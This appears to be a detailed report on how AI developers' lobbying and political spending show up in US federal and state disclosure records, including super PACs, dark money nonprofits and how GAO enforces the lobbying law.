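OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI give the same contact telephone number, and OpenAI's contact email address appears to belong to a law firm, Politicom Law. If the same lawyers handle all three companies' forms, the difference in detail probably comes from what each company chooses to disclose.

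### One company, several names

A search for a company's name can miss part of its lobbying. OpenAI files as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". Anthropic files as "Anthropic", but its outside firms have used other versions of the name. Congress.wiki, a site built on the filings, has one entry for "Anthropic, PBC", which shows $240,000 reported by the firm Aquia Group, and another for "Anthropic PBC", which shows a filing by Navigators Global with no reported spending.

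Sources also differ on when Anthropic started lobbying. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns on money in politics, says it was March 2024, when the company registered in its own name. According to the tracking site Legis1, Aquia Group's fees from Anthropic date back to March 2023.

Larger groups can also choose which company files. Public Citizen's references show that Meta files as "Meta Platforms, Inc. and various subsidiaries", so one report covers several businesses. Google files as "Google Client Services LLC", and Public Citizen had to combine its lobbying with that of Waymo, a self-driving car company also owned by Alphabet, when it counted clients. In July, Issue One had to add $740,000 to its half-year total when a separate report appeared from the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States.

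Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. Public Citizen notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are members, so some of that money may also be counted in their own totals as dues.

### Counting AI lobbying across the register

The fixed list of issue codes has no code for artificial intelligence, so Anthropic reported its lobbying under seven codes. Public Citizen found that filers who lobbied on AI chose a broader category and then wrote in the subject. Anyone who wants to measure AI lobbying therefore has to search the free text.

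Its study covered House lobbying data from 2020 to 2025. The study counted lobbyists if a filing mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or one of a few related terms, such as "large language model". The count rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025. For about 90 per cent of the lobbyists counted for 2025, a filing mentioned artificial intelligence itself. The 2025 count was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, based on a total of 13,699 from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics.

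Public Citizen counts any lobbyist whose filings mentioned AI at least once in the year, so a hospital association's lobbyist who raised it in one meeting counts the same as an Anthropic lobbyist who works on nothing else. Public Citizen warns that its phrase search also misses lobbyists who used different words. For example, someone who wrote "energy infrastructure" may well have been lobbying about data centres.

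The same study counted 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Unlike a count of lobbyists, this figure rises when a lobbyist takes on more AI clients. The number of clients reached 1,024, and corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the pairs.

Public Citizen's list of the clients with the most AI lobbyists begins with the US Chamber of Commerce (91), Microsoft (63), Meta (55) and Intuit (51), which makes tax and accounting software. The list also includes Netflix and Walmart, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The study shows that many industries now care about AI policy, but it provides little information about the companies that train the most advanced models, since their lobbying teams are still small.

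Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the fourth quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, and almost $130 million over the whole of 2025. It attributes some of the biggest increases to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the firms' earnings, so they wouldn't include the salaries of a company's own lobbyists.

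A later Bloomberg Government analysis, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), reported more than $53 million in AI lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent from the same quarter of 2025. That implies about $39 million for early 2025, which is more than the $37 million that the earlier analysis called a record at the end of that year. The counting rule probably changed between the two analyses, so their figures can't be combined to show a jump from $37 million to $53 million in three months.

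The LD-2 doesn't divide a firm's fee between subjects, so any figure for spending on AI lobbying depends on whether the analyst counts the whole fee whenever AI appears in the report, or only a share of it. Congress.wiki, for example, divides each filing's amount evenly across the issues mentioned. If a client pays $100,000 and its firm lists AI beside nine other issues, counting the whole fee gives $100,000 of AI lobbying and dividing it evenly gives $10,000. The true amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $100,000.

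Cain Hillier ran into this problem in *Feeling the Elephant* when he downloaded the Senate's lobbying reports in bulk to map which groups were spending most and on which AI issues. In one of his examples, a report from the end of 2024, Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000 for work by three lobbyists. A single entry in the report covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Hillier could look up the lobbyists' careers, but he couldn't tell which of these subjects they had spent their time on or whom they had met.

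Keyword searches also caused him trouble. "Safety" can mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing AI systems from acting against their makers' intentions, and a technology company might lobby on both. "Preemption", the overriding of state law by federal law, became a major AI issue only in mid-2025, and nearly all the earlier filings he found with that word concerned financial institutions.

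Hillier still found that large technology companies dominate the volume of filings, and that venture capital firms and industry groups also lobby steadily on export controls, copyright and safety. The LD-2 records fairly well who lobbies, but his plan failed on the questions about priorities. An issue code for AI would have spared him and Public Citizen much of the searching, but it wouldn't have shown how Microsoft's $60,000 was divided among issues.

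### Totals that disagree

Published lobbying figures can differ widely even for the same company and quarter. Google's report for the second quarter of 2026 gives $3.57 million, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Alphabet. The first-quarter figures were $2.9 million and $4.1 million, respectively.

Issue One's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI match the companies' own reports exactly, so it doesn't seem to have added the fees of outside firms. It more likely counted other Alphabet companies that file their own reports, such as Waymo. Both figures would then be correct, one for Google's filing entity and the other for the whole Alphabet group.

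Issue One found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations spent a total of $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. A subheading on the same analysis wrongly gives the period as April to June, which would double the rate of spending. The January to June period is consistent with Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), which put the first quarter at $20 million.

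Any double counting of dues must be small, since TechNet and NetChoice, the two associations with published second-quarter figures, spent only $500,000 between them. The choice of companies affects the total much more. The second-quarter figures that Issue One lists add up to about $21.5 million, nearly the whole total for the quarter, so that total cannot include Amazon, which also develops AI models and reported $4.36 million.

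Issue One also found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Like Public Citizen's study, this is a count of names on forms, so a part-time consultant counts as much as a head of government affairs.

Quartz puts the combined second-quarter lobbying spending of Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at $21.25 million, but the companies' individual reports add up to about $17.9 million. The difference is close to the $3.17 million that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, so Quartz's total may include those two companies.

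POGO's figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 can be tested in the same way. POGO said this was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. That is 38 per cent more than the $4.42 million the companies themselves reported for that quarter ($1.2 million, $1.97 million and $1.25 million).

The same gap appears in earlier periods. POGO's 61 per cent rise over a year implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $1.93 million for that quarter, and Nvidia averaged a little over $1.2 million a quarter that year, so the companies' own reports probably came to about $3.2 million. POGO's total since the start of 2024 is about $37 million, or $29.5 million without the latest quarter, while the companies' own reports for the same period add up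 to roughly $22.5 million.

Amended reports can't account for differences of this size. When Anthropic amended its report for the second quarter of 2025, the total rose by $10,000. It is much more likely that POGO added the amounts reported by the companies' outside lobbying firms to those the companies reported themselves. Ithildin did this openly for OpenAI. The company's own reports for 2023 to 2025 total about $5.01 million, and adding those of three outside firms (DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies) raises the total by 39 per cent, to about $6.95 million.

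Anthropic's outside firms would have a similar effect. Legis1 lists about $1 million in fees from Anthropic to Aquia Group, Tower 19 and Continental Strategy up to the third quarter of 2025, by which time Anthropic's own reports totalled about $3 million.

If this explanation is right, POGO counted the outside firms' fees twice, since the companies' own totals already include them. Assuming the fees were the same share in the third quarter as in the second, the three companies spent about $5.4 million, not $7.5 million. POGO's percentages may still be roughly right, since the same error would affect both figures in each comparison. By either count, the three companies' spending rose by more than half in a year.

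## Which political spending by AI developers stays off these reports?

Anthropic reported $1.97 million of federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. It has also given $20 million to a political nonprofit, but the quarterly report has no field for such a gift. Other laws make some of this money public, usually by requiring the recipient to report it. To work out what one company spent, a reader has to search several agencies' records and know which recipients to look for.

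Money is also only part of an industry's influence. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, or shaping what officials see as the problem. Thirteen raised advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten raised influence over academics. Nine mentioned companies' control of the information reaching officials, seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the industry's prestige. Of these channels, the LD-2 covers only advocacy at all well. The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works, and the study predates the AI super PACs, the first of which started in August 2025.

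### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. Companies may give unlimited sums to super PACs, unless they hold federal contracts. A contractor's executives can still give their own money, and the contractor can fund nonprofits and, in many states, state campaigns. Several AI developers sell to federal agencies, which may partly explain how they directed their political spending.

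A super PAC must report large purchases of election advertising to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. It names its donors later, in monthly or quarterly reports and extra ones around the election. So the public could see an advertising purchase made on 20 October 2026 within a day, but the super PAC did not have to name someone who donated that day until 3 December, a month after the election.

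*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) uses these filings to count $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats up to 3 November. Most of it came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has a super PAC for each party and an affiliated dark money nonprofit.

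The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the sum of those figures, although both sources' figures trace back to federal filings.

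It is unclear whether some smaller groups' spending should count as "AI money." *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. You Can Push Back campaigns mainly on AI regulation, but its money comes from a cryptocurrency billionaire.

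The fundraising totals the networks announce do not match the federal record either. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, a tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed that the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million. The rest may have gone to the nonprofit, or the announcement may have counted pledges.

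Public First's super PACs, by contrast, had reported spending $20.8 million but raising only $9.2 million. The slower timetable for reporting donors probably explains much of the difference.

Even a complete list of donors would not show where the money went. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint to the FEC accusing Leading the Future's two party committees, American Mission and Think Big, of paying suppliers through shell companies to conceal their spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, more than 90 per cent of each committee's spending went to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total by early May. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres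 as their addresses. These allegations concern the part of the FEC report that should identify who makes the advertisements.

### Company money and personal money

In September, Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. White's figure of $79 million is lower because it covers only spending on federal candidates. Gifts can also pay for state campaigns, staff and policy advertising, or go unspent. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the election, according to Stan.

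The $180 million figure combines company and personal money. The main gifts identified in press reports and filings are listed below, with Elon Musk's much larger spending for comparison.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Meta | Company | Its own political committees | $65 million, less $25 million refunded |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $20 million, possibly more |
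| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | Leading the Future | Among the largest donors |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Elon Musk | Owner of a developer | Midterm races generally | $446 million |

Meta and Anthropic together gave $85 million, a little under half of Campaign Legal Center's total if that total includes both gifts in full. Subtracting Meta's refunds leaves about $60 million. A developer report limited to company money would therefore have covered a large part of the industry's giving but missed most of the money behind Leading the Future.

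Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the companies that gave to Leading the Future. But CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) lists donors including Andreessen Horowitz, the AI software company Perplexity and Brockman, and does not name OpenAI itself as a donor.

If the reports had to include all donations by AI developers' owners and executives, they would catch gifts like Brockman's, but the AI industry's total would consist mostly of money that may have had little to do with AI. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn 2026) puts Musk's midterm spending at $446 million, more than five times White's count for all AI super PACs. Musk's company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but he has many other political interests.

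### Meta's state committees

Meta put its money mainly into state politics. Its political engagement page lists four committees through which it supports state candidates: the American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, and a California group abbreviated as "Meta California". All four are "527" organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers political groups. 527 organisations that work on state races generally report their donors and spending to the Internal Revenue Service or a state regulator.

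Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California group, according to New York Times figures cited in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Those gifts make up the whole $65 million, so the other two committees presumably got their money through one of those two groups.

In July and August the committees returned $25 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining further. The Times reported them on 16 October, one day after quarterly reports to the IRS were due. The disclosure worked in this case, but it took two or three months and depended on someone checking a committee whose name does not mention Meta. Meta also publishes a list of its corporate political contributions since 2013, but updates it only twice a year.

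In the 90 days before an election, California requires outside groups to report large contributions within a day. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, used state filings to find that technology interests had supplied at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups active in legislative races and had helped fund five of the ten largest spenders. The donors included Uber and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as well as Google and Meta, so the share does not measure AI developers' spending. A national total would require a similar analysis of filings in every state with a contested AI bill.

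### The nonprofits that need not name donors

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit files an annual tax return, and the public version gives its income, spending and grants but not its donors' names. The return covering a gift made in 2026 is normally due in May 2027, and the nonprofit can extend that to November. If the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit as the donor. The nonprofit's own donors usually aren't disclosed unless they gave specifically to influence a federal election.

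The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. According to CNBC, the gift can be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political campaigning. Sledge also mentions this restriction and links to a Reuters story of 22 July about a $20 million Anthropic donation. CNBC had described a gift of the same size two weeks earlier, so Anthropic may have made two, and no public register would show whether it did.

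The restriction keeps Anthropic's gift out of direct election spending, but a nonprofit that receives $20 million for education can shift other donors' unrestricted money to elections. The size of any such shift depends on what Public First Action would otherwise have spent on education, and outsiders cannot see its budget. Its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated.

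### Gifts to the president's projects

Inaugural gifts are an exception, because registered companies already list them on the LD-203. The inaugural committee must also name donors of $200 or more to the FEC within 90 days of the ceremony. Anastasakos attributes a $1 million gift to President Trump's inaugural fund in 2024 to Mark Zuckerberg, but the donor was Meta according to the linked Wall Street Journal story. Readers can check the filings to see which is right.

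Gifts towards the new White House ballroom have no comparable record. The money goes through a charity, the Trust for the National Mall, and charities do not have to publish their donors' names. The LD-203 covers payments to organisations that officials control, but it is unclear whether it covers a gift to an outside charity for a government building.

The amounts became public in October, when the Washington Post obtained a confidential list of donors to Trump's ballroom. *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump’s Ballroom* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the Post's description of "previously undisclosed contributors", some of whom had benefited from regulatory decisions or government contracts. Nvidia and Apple had each committed $25 million, according to *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta gave $5 million, and Google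 was also on the list.

For comparison, Nvidia reported $4.9 million of federal lobbying in all of 2025. *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, puts commitments by technology companies and executives at more than $126 million of $333 million. The $126 million includes firms such as Apple, whose main business is not AI, and some of the commitments may not have been paid.

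### State lobbying in California and New York

State lobbying, which Method A leaves out of the federal total, appears in the states' own registers. California's and New York's registers matter most for frontier developers because each state has passed a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties.

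A company that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm in California files a report every quarter, due at the end of the following month. The report lists the bills the company lobbied on, the agencies it lobbied, its payments to its own lobbyists and to lobbying firms, and its other payments to influence state decisions. These other payments include the cost of urging the public to contact officials and the pay of non-lobbyist staff who spend at least 10 per cent of their time in a month on lobbying work.

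California also requires a report from anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulation, even if they employ no lobbyist and hire no lobbying firm. This duty depends on spending rather than one employee's working hours. Similarly, an AI developer's duty to report would depend on the company itself.

In New York, lobbyists and organisations with their own lobbyists report every two months once they expect to spend or earn more than $5,000 in a year. Clients, including companies that lobby for themselves, also report twice a year. The reports list the bills and the people or public bodies lobbied, and they cover lobbying of local governments. Organisations that spend more than $15,000 a year on lobbying in the state, and at least 3 per cent of their total spending, must also disclose anyone who gave them more than $2,500. Charities are exempt from this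 rule, which can reveal donors to trade associations and advocacy groups whom federal law would leave anonymous.

Neither state requires companies to break down their spending by bill. A company's California report for the summer of 2025 might list SB 53 beside bills on data centres, privacy and children's safety, with a single total for all of them. The registers therefore don't show how much Meta or OpenAI spent on SB 53 or the RAISE Act alone. Johnson and Kimelman report that Meta spent a record sum on California lobbying in 2025, but the company was active on several subjects that year, including about half a dozen data centre bills.

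The reports also tend to arrive after the decision. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, but reports for July to September were not due until 31 October. In New York, Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. The reports covering the last weeks of those negotiations were due in mid-January.

California's legislature lets organisations register a position on a bill, which the federal register does not. On SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, Google's position was "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta's was "Concerns" and Anthropic's was at one stage "Support If Amended". On SB 53, Anthropic declared its support and OpenAI wrote in opposition. A researcher can compare these positions with the spending reports to learn which side a company took and roughly how much it spent that quarter.

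### Advertising aimed at the public

Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation. The advertisements would promote laws rather than candidates, so the group would not normally have to report them to the FEC.

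Congress requires television and radio stations to keep public files showing who sponsored each advertisement about a national political issue and the price. Stations usually post these files online within days. The law does not cover social media, where platforms decide what to publish about the ads they run.

Some of the campaign apparently took a form that even a platform's advertising archive could miss. Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a strongly worded press release from an opponent of the industry, summarises a WIRED investigation which found that Build American AI had used outside vendors to place undisclosed advertisements with influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers. If a vendor pays an influencer directly, viewers may not know that the post is an advertisement, let alone who financed it.

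Method C counts a company's own grassroots advertising, but a gift to an independent nonprofit that then buys advertisements is still hard to classify. California and New York count some of this advertising as lobbying when it urges people to contact state officials.

### Trade associations, think tanks and universities

Companies can also act through associations. At least three trade groups opposed the RAISE Act: the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC. All three are on the "representative list" of organisations that Meta says it worked with in 2025. The list has more than a hundred associations and coalitions, including the AI Infrastructure Coalition, AI Progress and the Data Center Coalition, as well as dozens of local chambers of commerce, but Meta gives no amounts.

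It also includes organisations of public officials, such as the US Conference of Mayors, the National Black Caucus of State Legislators and the Innovation and Technology Caucus of the Texas House. Meta says that joining a group or supporting its events does not mean it endorses the group's positions. That is reasonable, since a company may join a chamber of commerce for reasons unrelated to AI. But a reader cannot tell a token payment from one that finances a campaign.

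An association's tax return reports its total dues but, like most associations' LD-2s, does not list the members who paid them. New York's rule on funding sources is one of the few ways to find out who pays.

Funding for think tanks and universities is even harder to trace. Meta's list has a separate section for "third-party groups", including the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and the American Action Forum, whose count of AI bills POGO cited. Meta does not say which of these groups it funded, and being listed is not evidence that a group's research is biased. No federal law requires companies to publish their grants to such groups. However, a charitable foundation set up by a company must list its grants in its annual return, and many think tanks and academic journals require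 or volunteer some disclosure of funders.

These grants are easy to defend because few other funders can pay for research on the largest AI models, and a company's support can produce work that criticises it. But experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues were concerned that dependence on industry money could affect which questions academics study. A list of grants would let others look for that pattern, though it could not by itself show that money had changed anyone's conclusions.

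### Strategic advice

A consultant must contact officials to count as a lobbyist, so one who only tells a company which legislators to approach and what to say does not. The company should include the consultant's fee in its quarterly total if the advice supports the company's own lobbying contacts, but the LD-2 does not name the consultant. If the advice supports only an election or advertising campaign, the total may not include the fee.

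The campaign against AI laws relies heavily on consultants. Transformer traces much of it to alumni of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that also played a large part in the cryptocurrency industry's campaign. Citation Needed notes that Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC network.

When a super PAC pays such people, it has to report the payment to the FEC. But a payment through an intermediary, the practice at issue in Campaign Legal Center's complaint, would conceal the strategist as well as the advertising firm. When a company pays such people directly, there is normally no public record.

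### Written comments to agencies

The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts comments on proposed rules, but agencies usually publish them in full. Anyone can then read what a company asked for and why, which reveals more about its aims than a quarterly LD-2 report does.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines these comments to see whether industry was overwhelming regulators with its own evidence. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and filed freedom of information requests for 146 comments that the agencies had not published. Removing short submissions, mass-produced duplicates and unusable files left 2,664 of about 13,700 comments. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked the results against hand-labelled examples.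 They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses. About half of business comments cited the organisation's own work, but that was not unusual. Across all types of organisation, 38 commenters made 55 per cent of self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

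Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can control regulators' information through comments alone. But a comment with few citations can still contain persuasive claims about how a model works, particularly if only the model's developer can check them. The 709 business comments came from all kinds of companies, so a handful of frontier developers could behave differently without changing the averages. The study also does not measure whether agencies followed the advice in the comments, though it cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

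The comments are probably a low priority for a developer report, because readers could find them from a list of docket numbers. The table compares them with the other channels.

| Channel | Public record | Usual delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal super PACs | FEC reports by the super PAC | Large advertising purchases: one or two days. Donors: weeks or months | Donors behind a nonprofit; final payees |
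| Committees for state races | IRS or state filings by the committee | One day to several months | Records scattered across registers |
| Dark money nonprofits | Annual tax return | 5 to 11 months after the year ends | Donors' names |
| Inaugural gifts | FEC report by the committee; donor's LD-203 | Up to 90 days after the ceremony for the FEC report | Executives who are not lobbyists file nothing themselves |
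| White House ballroom gifts | No routine record of donors and amounts | None set | Who gave, and how much |
| State lobbying | Company and lobbyist reports to the state | California: a month after the quarter. New York: 15 days after each two-month period | Spending on each bill |
| Grassroots advertising | Broadcasters' files; some state lobbying reports | Days for broadcast | Online spending and paid influencers |
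| Trade associations | The association's LD-2 and tax return | LD-2: 20 days after the quarter | Each member's payment |
| Think tanks and universities | Voluntary lists, funding statements, foundation returns | Often a year or more | Direct company grants |
| Strategic advice | FEC report if a super PAC pays; otherwise usually none | As for super PACs | Consultants' names and fees |
| Written comments | The agency's public docket | Usually days or weeks | Unpublished comments |

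## Are the reports accurate, and is the duty enforced?

The lobbying totals that OpenAI and Anthropic report each quarter are their own estimates, and no official approves them before publication. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the reports, the GAO audits a small sample every year, and the US attorney's office in Washington pursues people who fail to file. Their work provides fairly good evidence that registered lobbyists can back up most of what they report, but very little evidence about unreported lobbying.

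### Who can check what

The statute, as reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Disclosure and Enforcement*, requires the Clerk and the Secretary to review reports and, "where necessary, verify and inquire". Under a later section, reproduced in FindLaw's *2 U.S.C. § 1607*, the act gives them no "general audit or investigative authority". They can write to a company about a doubtful entry, but they have no general power under the act to inspect its calendars or payroll.

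If a filer doesn't respond properly within 60 days of a written notice, the Clerk and the Secretary refer the case to the US attorney's office. Most referrals arrive within six months of the filing deadline, according to GAO. The US attorney's office then contacts the filer and waits up to 60 days before deciding whether to bring a case. A developer that skipped the report due on 20 July could hear nothing from prosecutors until January, and Congress might have voted on the relevant bill by then.

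The maximum civil fine is $200,000 for each violation, about a tenth of the lobbying expenses that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. The fine applies only to knowing violations, so a company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it when told is unlikely to be fined. A person who "knowingly and corruptly" breaks the law can go to prison for up to five years, and the Clerk and Secretary remind filers that a deliberate false statement to the government is a separate crime. The LDA does not allow a court to stop anyone from lobbying, even someone who has ignored the act completely.

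### What the annual audit found

GAO published its 19th annual audit in June 2026. Auditors drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 that covered July 2024 to June 2025, leaving out reports with no activity or with less than $5,000 of income or expenses. They interviewed each filer or a representative and asked them to confirm the main entries and provide supporting documents. Filers are not required to keep such documents, so a missing one does not prove that an entry is wrong.

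The auditors took a separate sample of 160 contribution reports, half of which listed contributions and half of which listed none. They compared these with Federal Election Commission records. The table gives the estimates for all reports, with the largest margin of error at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| What the auditors estimated | Share of reports | Margin of error (percentage points) |
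|---|---:|---:|
| Documents supported income or expenses | 94% | 10 |
| Documents supported every relevant issue code | 87% | 10 |
| Documents supported lobbying of the Senate, where reported | 84% | 10 |
| Documents supported lobbying of the House, where reported | 82% | 10 |
| Documents supported every agency, where reported | 81% | 14 |
| Documents supported every named lobbyist | 80% | 10 |
| A lobbyist's past government job may be missing | 22% | 9 |
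| Contribution report left out at least one reportable gift | 7% | 5 |

The 94 per cent figure is reassuring about the amounts reported, and only about 2 per cent of those reports differed from the documents by $10,000 or more. But it mostly concerns lobbying firms, whose income from a client should be easy to document. Judging by the names in GAO's list, the filer was its own client in only 11 of the 101 reports. Such a company has to estimate how much of its employees' time went to lobbying, which is harder to document and easier to get wrong. Eleven reports are too few to show how well these companies do it.

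Disclosure of lobbyists' past government jobs is a persistent weakness. The auditors looked up each lobbyist's career on firms' websites and on LegiStorm, a commercial database, then asked about any job that seemed to be missing. They could not be sure they had found every job, so the true rate of omissions could be higher.

The check on contributions is the stronger part of the audit because the auditors could compare the reports with independent election records. Fourteen of the 160 reports left out at least one contribution, including four that listed none. The audit's estimate implies that about 2,500 of the 35,735 contribution reports filed that year were incomplete. The check would miss payments that election records don't cover, such as the cost of a dinner honouring a senator.

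Contact from an auditor also prompts lobbyists to recheck their reports. Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports, three of them after learning of the review but before the interview. After an earlier audit, GAO suggested that its contact "may spur some lobbyists to more closely scrutinize their reports", according to Mondaq's *GAO Report Highlights Trends in Lobbying Disclosure Act Compliance and Enforcement*. If so, unaudited reports probably contain more errors.

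For 2016 to 2024, the auditors mistakenly expected documents for every issue code, agency and lobbyist on a form, even those that the filer had told them were not relevant that quarter. This understated compliance by up to 11 percentage points. Correcting the error raised the share of 2024 reports with documents for every named lobbyist from 73 to 84 per cent. Older news coverage of these audits may therefore make filers look worse than they were.

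The larger limit is that the law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, or to determine whether a report includes all the lobbying that took place. Roll Call made the same objection about an earlier audit in *GAO Report on Lobbying*. Because GAO's audit covers only people who file, it can't measure how many people comply with the duty to file.

### Missing reports and penalties

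For filing years 2016 to 2025, the US attorney's office received 12,391 referrals. By December 2025, the filers in about 46 per cent of them had complied, meaning only that they had filed the missing report. All the referrals were for failures to file, so they don't show how often prosecutors look into a report that is on time but false.

The 46 per cent figure probably makes active lobbyists look less compliant than they are. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm in question, and officials said they could not locate the person in about 10 per cent of referrals. But slow follow-up is an old complaint. In Roll Call's *GAO most lobbyists follow disclosure rules but some leave out details* (2022), Craig Holman of Public Citizen said "very little action is being done" to make referred lobbyists comply. At that time, 72 per cent of 3,473 referrals from the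 previous decade were pending.

Compliance after referral has since improved. Successive GAO audits found that, among referrals for missing quarterly reports alone, 26 per cent had complied by January 2024 and 36 per cent by December 2024. The 46 per cent figure is not directly comparable because it also covers contribution reports. In 2025 the office began to email late filers automatically, and officials say that people answer emails faster than letters or calls.

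As of February 2026, the office had only one full-time compliance coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and it assigned lawyers as needed. Its only full-time civil investigator for lobbying cases had retired in 2025, and the office planned to hire a replacement. Officials told GAO that they had enough authority and resources. They reported taking no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025, and the 2018 rule on disclosing convictions has never led to a prosecution.

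Earlier penalties were rare and mostly small. *Firms Pay Penalties for LDA Violations, Fines Total $47,000* (2005) describes three settlements, the largest for $25,000. Two Virginia lobbying firms agreed to pay $50,000 and $30,000 in 2012, according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Announces Two New Lobbying Disclosure Act Enforcement Actions* (2012). A year later prosecutors sued Biassi Business Services, which had allegedly ignored several warnings. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Files First Real Lobbying Disclosure Act Enforcement Action* (2013) describes the suit as apparently the first such complaint that did not come from a negotiated settlement. The government won a $200,000 default judgment.

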